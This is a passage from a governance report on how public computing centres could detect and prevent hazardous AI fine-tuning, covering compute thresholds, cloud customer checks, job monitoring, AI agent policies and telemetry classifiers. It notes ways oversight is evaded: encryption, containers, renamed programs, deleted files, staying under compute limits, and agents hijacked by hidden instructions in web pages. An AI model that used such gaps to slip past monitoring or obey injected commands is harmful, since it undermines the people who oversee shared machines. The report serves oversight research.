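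Another option is to add the compute used to train the original model to that of any later fine-tuning, as California's law does for its own threshold. For a published model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training, the total would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This total is a better guide to what the finished model can do, but it is the same for every user who fine-tunes that model, whatever their purpose.

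The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act take almost the opposite approach. Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for it as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The biologist would use far less. The Act also exempts models that researchers develop and use solely for science, so it doesn't cover much of the work on public clusters.

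The revoked US threshold was more promising because it depended on a model's subject as well as its size. A specialised biological model might be dangerous with much less compute than a general one. But the threshold covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers about viruses would not have counted. The reporting requirement also applied to companies, so a university group might not have had to report.

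Compute thresholds also become outdated. As researchers find more efficient training methods, they need less compute to get the same abilities, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it would once have covered.

### What a refused user would pay elsewhere

Now suppose that ACCESS's reviewers become suspicious of the colleague and refuse him computing time. He can rent GPUs by the hour from a commercial cloud company. Prices vary with the provider, the type of GPU and the length of the contract, so this table uses a round $3 per GPU-hour for illustration:

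| Run or allocation | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague's fine-tuning run | 30 | $90 |
| Explore project | 3,000 | $9,000 |
| Accelerate project | 22,500 | $67,500 |
| Run of 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $210,000 |
| Largest UK Open Access award | 1.4 million | $4.2 million |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $210 million |

Storage and data transfer would add to these costs. But even at $10 per GPU-hour, the colleague's run would cost only $300, which he could put on a credit card. He might not need a cloud company, since a single suitable GPU in an office could finish the run in a little over a day.

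Refusal is mostly an inconvenience for a determined person with a small project, who can easily rent compute elsewhere, but it is a serious obstacle for a large project because few academic groups could pay for a million GPU-hours themselves. The greater effect of refusal on large projects is a better reason for programmes to review large requests closely than the idea that those requests are more dangerous.

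Refusal may do more good with careless researchers. The biologist does not want to build a weapon, and if a reviewer explained why her model worried him, she would probably change the plan or decide not to publish the weights. She is unlikely to secretly rent GPUs to continue.

A public centre has other reasons to refuse. It has a duty not to help with a weapons project, even if the user could get the same help elsewhere for $90. Refusal would also deny him the free advice of the centre's staff, and if he paid a cloud company instead, he would leave a financial record that investigators could follow. But the company would have no reason to look at him more closely unless somebody told it about the refusal.

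The trade in advanced chips provides some evidence about displacement. From the early 2020s, the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the most powerful AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of these chips, and that Chinese companies appeared to be able to legally rent time on them in data centres there.

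The import figures overstate how much renting there was, because some of the chips were probably being smuggled to China. The customers were companies with large budgets and a strong commercial motive, whereas a graduate student who loses an allocation may give up. Still, restricting one source of computing power didn't stop buyers from looking for another, and a small project is much easier to move than a large one.

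### Proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers

If refused users can go to commercial clouds, cloud companies could check customers too. Banks already have to verify who their clients are under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend the idea to companies that provide computing power. They argued that this would give the government more oversight of frontier AI development, provide some warning of sudden advances, and close gaps in export controls.

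*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud companies, in which they would protect AI systems from theft, keep records that policymakers could use, verify what customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment on export policy, Heim and Egan point out that renting out chips has an advantage over selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a buyer keeps the chip for good. The company also knows how much compute each customer uses, because it bills for it. Public clusters can also cut off users and track how much compute they use.

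These controls target the heaviest users, on the view that they pose the largest risk to national security. This keeps the number of checks manageable and makes sense if the worry is a foreign competitor training a frontier model. But the colleague's $90 run would be among the smallest on any commercial cloud, so a scheme aimed at the largest customers would not cover him.

### The US proposal of January 2024

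The US government came close to adopting a version of this idea. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It would have applied to US companies that provide "infrastructure as a service", meaning they rent out computers on which customers can run their own software.

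BIS was responding to two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rented servers from American companies to attack American targets, then quickly moved to new servers. Executive Order 14110 added a concern that foreigners could rent machines from the same companies to train AI models that would help with cyberattacks.

Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had to do the following:

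1. Verify the identity of every foreign customer. The company would collect at least a name, a postal address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024).
2. Make sure that foreign resellers, which rent its computers and let them out again, did the same.
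3. Report to the Commerce Department when it knew of a deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.
4. Certify each year that its checks, and those of its resellers, met the rules.

The department could also have ordered companies to restrict or close the accounts of a particular foreign person or of customers from a country with many malicious users. A cloud company could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it followed approved security practices.

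In 2021, before the AI provisions existed, BIS asked for comments on the identity checks and received 21 responses. Commenters reported that cloud companies did not all collect the same information before opening an account, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. ACCESS asks for considerably more, so a user it turns away may find it easier to open an account with a cloud company, as long as he can pay.

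Commenters mostly supported identity checks, but some doubted they would work, because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. Others warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive customers to foreign cloud companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the main American business lobby, later called know-your-customer (KYC) requirements costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to encourage good security practices and revise or withdraw the 2021 order.

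The Chamber's members would have had to pay for the checks, so its view isn't surprising. But its doubts that the checks would work fit ACCESS's experience. ACCESS had far fewer users and still struggled to keep its records of their employers up to date. A false identity is also more useful on a commercial cloud, where users don't need a PI to vouch for them.

The proposal never became a final rule, as far as public records show. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal, based on a March 2025 copy. By then Trump had revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirement. The March 2026 notice on GovInfo still lists the 2021 order among the government's measures against foreign cyberattacks. BIS could therefore probably still require identity checks, but it would need another legal basis for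 the reports on AI training.

A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would have Congress require the checks instead (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The companies would also have to alert intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if a customer had links to certain foreign entities. The bill's title refers to training AI models, but its ban on accounts applies to customers who use the cloud for malicious cyber activity, so it might not cover a foreign customer who trained a dangerous biological model.

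### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government has since made customer checks a condition of some licences to export advanced chips. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), recipients must screen their customers rigorously so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It concerns data centres that use US-controlled chips to provide computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. A licence is also needed if a foreign data centre starts doing this with chips it already has.

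Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers and keep records of the answers. If a centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

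The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100-class GPU performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 GPUs

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low. It is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence as a small order, but it is still more GPUs than DeltaAI has. At 40% utilisation, 750 GPUs could complete a 10^23 FLOP run in about four days, or the colleague's fine-tuning run in less than three minutes.

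This limit also differs from those in the AI Act and California's law because it restricts how much computing power a customer can use at once, rather than the total used for a training run. A Chinese company that stayed just under 750 GPUs could pass the EU's threshold in about 13 months. That delay could matter a great deal to a company competing at the frontier but would barely affect someone fine-tuning a small model.

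The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote use. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law, so it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) still advises companies to prepare for enforcement. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

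The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule, like the nationality rules at public clusters, would miss the colleague if he is an American paying with his own card. A KYC scheme that covered everyone would establish his name, but it would give the cloud company no reason to refuse him unless the company also asked what he planned to train or had heard from ACCESS why he was turned down.

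## What operators record while jobs run, and how they enforce the rules

Suppose the biologist's colleague passes every check and starts his fine-tuning run on a public cluster. The run needs 30 GPU-hours, which takes seven and a half hours on one four-GPU node. Monitoring software records a lot about the job as it runs, and administrators could open his files. But centres keep most of these records to charge projects, help users and catch intruders, so probably nobody is looking for what he is doing.

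### The records one job leaves

Centres differ in what they collect, but a typical job leaves most of these records:

| Record | Who can see it | How long it lasts | Who routinely looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, project, times and nodes | User, PI, staff | Often years | Staff, for charges and usage reports |
| Submission script | User, administrators | Until the job ends, unless the centre archives it | Support staff, when a job fails |
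| Programs and libraries | Staff | The centre decides | Staff, mostly as totals for the whole machine |
| Processor, memory, network and power use | User, staff, often the PI | The centre decides | Staff, when a job is slow or wasteful |
| Login session | A few security staff | The centre decides | Software that searches for intruders |
| Stored files | User, chosen project members, administrators | Until the user or the centre deletes them | Hardly anyone outside the project |

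The Slurm scheduler can record who ran each job, which project was charged, when the job started and ended, and which nodes it used. How much it stores depends on the centre's settings, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits* in SchedMD's Slurm documentation. A centre can hardly bill for computing time without the basic records, and Slurm keeps them indefinitely unless the centre sets it to delete old ones.

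The submission script is more revealing because it contains the commands the user wanted to run. Administrators can print Slurm's copy while the job is waiting or running, but keeping it afterwards is optional. In *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, Edmon (2019) asked for an option to keep scripts because users who needed help often didn't send them or couldn't remember what they had submitted. In *enabling job script archival* (DelVento, 2023), Edmon warned another administrator, who was about to turn the option on, that stored scripts had made Edmon's database enormous under earlier versions of Slurm. Andrus (2024) keeps only the last two weeks of scripts, for debugging.

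Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* tells users that the centre routinely logs, archives and analyses the contents of their scripts, the programs they run and the storage they use. The centre says it does this to give feedback on performance and make better use of the machines.

Even an archived script may reveal little about a training run. It usually starts a program in another file, such as train.py, which reads training data stored elsewhere. The archive would preserve the program's filename but not its contents, and the user could change or delete both the program and the data after the job finished.

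### Programs and performance

XALT is a tool that records which programs and software libraries people use on a cluster. TACC's *XALT* describes it as a way for support staff to understand what users run. It works in two stages:

1. When a user builds a program, XALT adds a hidden mark to it and records which libraries it uses.
2. When someone runs the program, Linux loads a small piece of XALT's code with it. This code runs just before the program starts and again after it finishes, and it writes a record of the run.

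XALT can also track the packages that a Python program loads. According to its documentation, it adds less than a hundredth of a second to each recorded run, so users are unlikely to notice it. But each centre has to choose which programs to track, because recording every small command would overwhelm the database. XALT also misses programs with all their libraries built in, unless the user built them with XALT's version of the build tool.

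For the colleague's job, XALT might record Python, PyTorch and a library for language models. The biologist's protein job would produce the same list. Most users give their own programs sensible names, but a user with something to hide can choose any name.

XDMoD, which many academic centres use to analyse their machines, measures how heavily each job uses the hardware. According to the XDMoD documentation, software on every node takes readings every 30 seconds, and XDMoD combines them with the scheduler's records to summarise each job. One node would produce about 900 sets of readings during the colleague's run. The first objective listed in ACCESS's *Open XDMoD* is to help users make efficient use of their allocations.

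The summary may come too late to stop anything. At the Medical College of Wisconsin, XDMoD processes its data at midnight and displays a job the following day, according to the college's *XDMoD*. If the colleague started in the morning, he could have copied his weights off the cluster by evening. Other systems are faster. LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, samples every running job on SuperMUC-NG every two minutes, according to its *HPC Report*.

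LRZ lets ordinary users see only their own jobs, while a project's "master user" can see everyone's in the project. The monitoring system ClusterCockpit gives project managers a similar view to help them find problems within their own group. The biologist could use a tool like this to notice that her colleague had run an unexpected job. If she checked regularly, she would be more likely than the centre's staff to realise that something was wrong.

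Monitoring software can also measure how much data passes between nodes, and Slurm can record the energy a job uses if the centre installs the right plug-in. Security staff may separately log connections to the internet. If the colleague downloads his training data over an encrypted connection, the network log can show where it came from and roughly how large it was, but not what it contained. Inferring a job's purpose from such measurements is much harder than collecting them.

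### Recorded keystrokes and stored files

People normally log in to a cluster through SSH, a program that encrypts everything they type. The encryption prevents both outsiders and the centre's network monitors from reading the session. NERSC therefore runs a modified version of SSH that records most of a user's keystrokes and everything its systems display on the user's screen. It also records sessions that users open from NERSC to machines elsewhere.

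The recordings go to Zeek, a program that searches them for signs that a thief is using the account. NERSC calls stolen credentials the greatest threat to its security and keeps the recordings on protected systems that very few people can use. It tries to filter out passwords but warns users that some will still be recorded. In its first few years the system covered about 4,000 accounts and 52,000 logins a day, so software had to check nearly all the recordings.

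NCSA, which runs DeltaAI, has a similar policy that dates from its Blue Waters supercomputer. The policy allows staff to monitor all user activity, including encrypted sessions. NCSA says it adopted this because stolen credentials had caused 25% of security incidents on its machines.

Zeek would have little reason to flag the colleague, since he is using his own account in an ordinary way. But if someone later reported him, security staff could use the recording to look up which files he had opened and which commands he had typed, even if he had since deleted the files.

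The best evidence would be the training data and the weights, but these may disappear quickly. Large jobs usually keep their working files in scratch space, which is fast temporary storage. Southern Methodist University in Texas deletes scratch data older than 60 days without warning, according to its *Policies and Guidelines*. The colleague could delete his much sooner. Some centres make backups. NERSC may keep its backups indefinitely, but users can ask it to exclude particular directories.

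### The power to open files

NERSC and Idaho National Laboratory (INL) both tell users to expect no privacy. Under their policies, staff may open any file without telling the owner or asking permission. They may also keep copies of files, messages and network traffic indefinitely, and share what they find with the Department of Energy and the police.

INL reserves the right to monitor everything, whereas NERSC claims in its policy that it "actively monitors the content of all activities". People can't read all of that content, so most of this monitoring must be automatic.

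An administrator needs no special equipment to use these powers. Linux has an administrator account, called root, that can read any unencrypted file on the machine. INL says that it doesn't encrypt its storage and that its administrators, who are all US citizens, have access to every user's home and project directories for routine support. At a centre like this, an administrator could check the colleague's training data just by opening a folder.

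INL also requires users to ask before they change what they use the machines for, which would give staff a reason to act on what they found. The policy's example is a user who requested an account for a method in computational chemistry and now wants to simulate stars. The colleague's switch from protein data to weapons data would probably count as such a change, even though both are fine-tuning jobs. External users must describe their work when they renew their accounts each year.

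In the United States, a user's consent removes much of the legal risk of recording a session, which is one reason centres make people accept these policies before they log in. European centres have less freedom because logs that identify a user are personal data under EU law. A centre needs a specific and lawful purpose for collecting them and shouldn't keep them longer than that purpose requires. A centre that collected login records to catch thieves might need a new justification to search them for researchers who had changed research topic.

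### Encryption, containers and confidential data

A user can make inspection harder by encrypting data before uploading it. A routine scan of stored files would then find only encrypted data. But the job has to decrypt the data to train on it, so an administrator who already suspected the user could capture the decrypted data while the job was running. Some recent GPUs can use encryption to hide data even from the machine's owner, but users can't normally turn this on without the centre's help.

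Containers cause a milder problem. A container packs a program and its libraries into a single file so that the program runs the same way on any cluster. Administrators can usually look inside, but a tool like XALT may miss the programs in a container unless the centre has made special arrangements. Many researchers use containers for convenience, so using one is no reason for suspicion.

Some users also have good reasons to keep administrators out of their files. Oak Ridge's computing facility (OLCF) accepts company-owned and export-controlled research, and its *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) sets out security measures that everyone doing such work must follow. An administrator who opened a company's files or patient records to look for hazardous training might break the promises under which users brought in that data.

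Singapore's national supercomputing centre, NSCC, largely avoids the problem with patient records because its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2022) requires users to anonymise personal data or keep it off the machine. The rule is meant to protect the people in the data, but it also makes inspecting files easier to justify. A centre that does hold confidential data could limit inspections to a few staff who have agreed to the same restrictions as the researchers.

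### From a killed job to a criminal investigation

Software handles most everyday enforcement, without anyone having to decide whether the user meant harm. Slurm stops a job that exceeds its time limit and can stop one that uses more memory than it reserved. Storage quotas prevent a user from filling the disks.

Staff step in when a job interferes with other users. Under Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy*, they may kill a job without warning if it uses too many resources, sits idle, or runs on a login node, one of the shared machines where users edit files and submit jobs. Repeated abuse leads to formal warnings and then suspension, and staff may notify the principal investigator of a major infraction.

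Centres can impose heavier penalties for serious misuse. NERSC can take away a project's computing time, which punishes the whole team. NSCC can report users to their employers, and it reminds them that misuse may be a crime under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act. In the United States, a federal agency's inspector general can investigate misuse of machines the agency pays for and refer cases to prosecutors.

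The PI has much of the responsibility for oversight. In a May 2026 addendum to its user agreement, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) makes the PI, or a deputy, responsible for overseeing everyone on the project and making sure they follow the rules. NLR and NSCC have similar requirements. This arrangement takes a centre almost no effort, but a PI who reports a team member could lose the allocation.

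The rules are clearest for offences that centres have already seen. INL and NSCC both explicitly forbid cryptocurrency mining. Staff would have to rely on a vaguer rule, such as INL's general ban on malicious activity, to act against a model that helps design weapons.

### Bitcoin on two NSF-funded supercomputers

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented kind of misuse by legitimate users. Miners run huge numbers of calculations to try to earn new units of a digital currency, so free supercomputer time is attractive to them. In March 2014, the National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG) described a researcher who had used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-supported computing at two universities to mine bitcoins then worth $8,000 to $10,000.

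The researcher claimed to have been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both reported that the researcher had logged in remotely and might have tried to hide the activity, in one case by going through a mirror site in Europe. The researcher lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF imposed a government-wide suspension, which generally stops a person from receiving federal grants and contracts.

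The government later auctioned the bitcoins, whose price had risen enormously, and NSF got back almost $820,000, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*.

The investigators received reports of the abuse, but their published account omits what first exposed the researcher and how long the mining had gone on. The case is therefore good evidence that centres punish misuse when they find it, but not that they find it quickly. The amount is also worrying, because at $3 per GPU-hour, $150,000 would buy 50,000 GPU-hours today, more than 1,600 times what the colleague needs.

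Mining should also be easier to recognise than misuse that involves fine-tuning a model, which can't be identified from the fine-tuning alone. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to mine bitcoin on an academic cluster, so finding the software is nearly enough to show misuse.

### The European intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe with stolen logins. In *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), INCIBE, a Spanish government security centre, counted nearly a dozen affected machines and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Jülich research centre in Germany shut down three systems, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. Edinburgh took ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, offline and had to replace every password and SSH key, according to Infosecurity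 Magazine.

An SSH key is a file that lets a user log in without typing a password. Users can protect the key with a passphrase, but the administrators of the cluster they connect to can't tell whether they have. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to. Someone who breaks into one account may therefore find keys to other clusters and the addresses of those clusters.

James Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had about 400 users. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, gives an unusually detailed timeline:

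- **3 May.** This is the start of the period in which the team later assumed that Balena had been under attack.
- **11 May, 11:23 p.m.** Bath's cluster manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning about ARCHER to the system administrator. Its vague subject line didn't help.
- **12 May.** Three staff formed a team in the early afternoon and asked Davenport to lead it. By late evening they knew that someone had got into Balena.
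- **13 May, 3:27 p.m.** The administrator told users that Balena was offline.
- **22 May.** Balena returned to service.

The intruders may therefore have had about nine days before anyone at Bath began to investigate, while the colleague's run would take less than a day. After the warning, Bath took another 40 hours to shut the machine down. During that time, Davenport discovered that the mail system had been treating the team's messages about the incident as spam.

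An outside warning, rather than its own monitoring, alerted Bath. The warning came from staff at Jülich, who told the German branch of Cray, the supercomputer manufacturer. That branch told the British branch, which told ARCHER. Davenport criticises centres for keeping information to themselves and notes that universities without the right contacts were much worse off than Bath.

Investigators found a hidden file that gave the intruders root access, along with a tool that was probably for altering logs. Anyone who gains root can erase the records staff would use to investigate, which is a good reason to send logs to a separate machine, as NERSC does with its SSH recordings.

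The purpose of the attack is still in dispute. A security team at EGI, which coordinates research computing in Europe, said that a malicious group was targeting academic centres to mine cryptocurrency. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reports that Cado Security, a British company, thought the group had used a known Linux flaw to install software for mining Monero. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage, and he wrote in 2026 that people without access to classified information still didn't know how the hack worked. If he is right, about a dozen centres had their machines disrupted and handed over their evidence without ever learning what the intruders wanted.

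### AI agents under a researcher's account

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands, edit files and submit jobs for someone. On a cluster, it acts under that person's account. If a biologist whom the centre has vetted uses an agent, the agent can do almost anything she can, and the centre logs all its actions as hers.

Centres have begun to write rules for agents, and they agree that the user is responsible for what an agent does. Purdue, for example, treats every command from an agent as if the user had typed it. Centres disagree on how much freedom an agent should have.

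NERSC allows agents to help with approved projects under the user's direction and recommends technical limits on which files the agents can change. The National Center for Atmospheric Research tells users not to let an agent run commands without asking first (NSF NCAR, *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*). The University of Southern California's research computing centre supplies fixed permissions that, for example, stop an agent from reading the user's private SSH keys (USC CARC, *AI Coding Agents*).

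The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is the strictest. It bans any arrangement in which an agent repeatedly acts without human approval until it reaches a goal. Instructing the agent to follow the rules doesn't count as oversight. Staff may stop anything that looks like an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended.

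The same policy permits and encourages training and fine-tuning. The biologist would break its rules on agents if she left one to improve her protein model overnight, but a colleague who fine-tuned a model on weapons data by hand would not. Arizona's rules on agents mainly protect a shared machine from runaway programs, which is sensible, but they have little to do with how dangerous the finished model is.

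Approval rules are also hard to follow in practice, because an agent may ask permission for dozens of trivial steps, such as listing the files in a folder, and people soon stop reading what they approve. NERSC warns about this too. Ian Ross, of the University of Wisconsin's computing centre, joked about it in his talk *YOL-No* (Ross, 2026). He also reported there that agents were worsening problems on login nodes and filling users' scripts with invented options.

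The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, allows an agent on the user's own computer to connect to the machine. It forbids giving access to an agent on a system the user doesn't control, such as an online chatbot, because this amounts to letting another party use the account. LUMI also warns that hidden instructions in web pages and documents can take over an agent. A stranger could then issue commands through a vetted user's account.

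These rules will be difficult to enforce. Staff can spot a well-known agent running on a login node, but an agent on the biologist's laptop can send commands through her normal SSH connection. Those commands look much like her own, except that they arrive faster. Arizona acknowledges that an agent's actions can be hard to reconstruct after an incident and expects users to help.

### How much staff could check

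DeltaAI runs more than 4,000 jobs a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take about 44 people working eight-hour days, weekends included. Five minutes is enough to read a script and glance at some performance charts, but not to understand a training dataset.

Checking a random 1% of jobs would take one person about three and a half hours a day. If the colleague needed ten jobs, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was checked. That might deter him a little, but the checker would still have to recognise what the job was.

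Centres could do better by auditing a few projects each month instead, starting with those that train models on biological or security data. With the powers NERSC and INL already have, staff could copy the files before contacting the PI, so a dishonest user would have no time to delete anything.

However, most people who run clusters are experts in computers. An administrator who opened the colleague's folder might see thousands of technical papers or long strings of letters and not know whether they belonged in a protein project. A centre would need a biologist to review the files and someone with the authority to stop the job during the review.

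## Whether a hazardous training run can be recognised from its traces

Staff can't review every job on a busy cluster, so it would help if software could pick out the few that deserve a closer look. Workload classification means inferring what kind of program a job is running from its telemetry, such as the power, memory and network readings that many centres already collect. Researchers have worked on it since at least 2010, at first to catch people misusing supercomputers and more recently to detect AI training.

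A centre that wants to prevent hazardous training needs to know three things about a job:

1. Is it training an AI model?
2. How large is the training run?
3. Will the finished model be dangerous?

Telemetry is good evidence of whether a job is training a model, and it helps staff estimate the size of the run. It is very poor evidence of whether the run is dangerous, because the same program can train on harmless or harmful data.

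### How software sorts jobs

Suppose a centre wants software that separates AI training from everything else. Its staff would go through roughly these steps:

1. They run many programs they already know and record the telemetry, for example each GPU's power draw, memory use and temperature once a second.
2. They cut the recordings into short windows of perhaps 30 seconds and reduce each window to a few dozen numbers, called features. These might include the average power, how much it varies, and whether it rises and falls in a regular rhythm.
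3. They label each window "training" or "not training" and give most of them to a learning program, which finds the combinations of features that go with each label. The result is a classifier.
4. They test the classifier on the windows they held back. All the windows from one run should stay together, or the test will include runs that were partly in the training data and the score will be too high.
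5. On the live cluster, software calculates the same features for every new job, and the classifier gives a probability that the job is training a model. If the probability is above a limit that staff have chosen, a person examines the job.

Most of the researchers below used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the average power is above 400 watts.

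Accuracy is the share of all jobs that a classifier labels correctly, but it doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. Recall is the share of the jobs it is looking for that it finds, precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags. A classifier that flags nearly everything can have high recall and very low precision.

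### Early work at Berkeley Lab

In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) asked whether a centre could tell if a job matched what the user had applied to do, what the user normally ran, or something the machine should never run. He used logs of the messages that a program's processors send one another. The pattern of messages depends on the algorithm. In many physical simulations, for example, each processor handles one patch of space and mostly exchanges data with its neighbours.

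Peisert tested nine runs of scientific programs, each on 256 processors. His first attempt, which described each processor separately, mostly failed. When he summarised a whole run in 12 numbers, two of his four learning methods identified eight of the nine. Both failed on Hypre, an equation-solving program that wasn't in the training data. Such a classifier can only assign the labels it was built with, so it will mislabel a new program.

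*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) reports a larger experiment, with 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs. The best classifiers scored about 88% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Most errors came from confusing programs that used similar algorithms or the same libraries. Paratec was the hardest to identify, with a recall of 63%, and the classifier sometimes confused it with VASP, which is also a materials science program.

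Whalen and colleagues suggested that a classifier would be much better at identifying the type of computation than the exact program. Identifying the type would be enough to detect someone running the wrong kind of algorithm. But the suggestion is discouraging for recognising hazardous training, because two fine-tuning jobs that differ only in their data are far more alike than Paratec and VASP.

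Logging messages can slow a program down, so Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured electricity use instead. In experiments between 2015 and 2017, they attached one sensor to the power supply of a rack of 36 nodes and took 120 readings a second. They ran 12 benchmarks, small programs that imitate scientific ones, 50 times each, and left out those that finished too quickly to analyse.

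When only one program was running on the rack, the classifier identified three of the remaining ten perfectly. It also found every run of a sorting program named IS, but with a precision of only 17%, so about five out of six IS alerts were wrong. Copos and Peisert then combined recordings to imitate a busy rack. Accuracy fell, although the programs that used the most power were still fairly easy to recognise.

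The paper's method could only identify programs it had been given examples of. The paper doesn't treat this as a serious problem, because a few dozen programs account for most of the work on many scientific machines. That reasoning is less reassuring on an AI cluster, where users write their own training scripts and change them every week.

### Telling AI training from other work

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned to GPU jobs and invited other researchers to compete at classifying them. They ran and labelled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 types of neural network, some of them different sizes of the same design. Entrants get about a minute of readings from seven GPU sensors and have to identify which type of network was being trained.

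The organisers' best classifier reached 93% accuracy using a minute of data from the middle of each job. None of their classifiers did better than about 83% using the first minute, possibly because programs load and prepare their data in similar ways. Every job in the challenge was AI training, so the results don't show that software can tell training from other computing.

Two studies from 2026 do address that. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia GPUs once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the newest data-centre hardware:

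- 867 runs trained or fine-tuned a model;
- 352 used a finished model to produce answers or images, which is known as inference;
- 185 did something else, such as physics simulations, video processing or cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2% accurate at deciding whether a GPU was training a model. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. They didn't split any run's windows between the classifier's training and test data, so these scores are probably not inflated by the same run appearing in both. They also left out each GPU model in turn, and the classifier was more than 99% accurate for ordinary jobs on the omitted model.

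Training is recognisable because it involves more work than inference. Inference only makes predictions, while training also calculates how each weight should change and then updates it. These phases repeat every round and affect the GPU's power use.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured this rhythm directly. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 published language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though its training data excluded the models in each test. The weight update was the most distinctive part because the GPU briefly draws less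 power while it moves numbers in and out of memory.

Most public clusters don't need a probe on every GPU, which would be expensive. Such probes are meant for an inspector who doesn't trust the machine's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concerns a similar situation, in which an adversary may control both the GPU and the computer around it. At a public cluster, the centre's staff control the operating system and want to know what a user is doing, so they can generally rely on the GPU's built-in readings. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that Perlmutter, NERSC's main supercomputer, can already provide a series of GPU readings for every job on its compute nodes.

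Accuracy would probably be lower in daily use. Both 2026 studies used only Nvidia GPUs, but some clusters, such as LUMI, have AMD ones. The researchers also knew what every job was, while users of a real cluster constantly bring new programs, some of which don't fit either label. *Minos* (2026), a study of how GPU programs use power, includes two such programs: DeePMD, which uses a neural network inside a simulation of molecules, and OpenFold, which uses one to predict how proteins fold. A determined user may also disguise a job.

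Even knowing for certain that a job is training a model might not tell staff much, because a large share of the jobs on an AI cluster are supposed to do that. The finding is more useful when it conflicts with the project's application, as Peisert had in mind. If a project was given time for ocean simulations and one member spends a week fine-tuning a language model, staff have a good reason to ask why. The biologist's colleague would not stand out in this way, because his project is supposed to fine-tune a model.

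### How large the run is

The size of a run is easier to estimate, since the accounts already record how many GPUs each job reserved and for how long. That is enough to set an upper limit. Even at an H100-class GPU's peak speed, the colleague's 30 GPU-hours can't amount to more than:

30 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 10^20 FLOP

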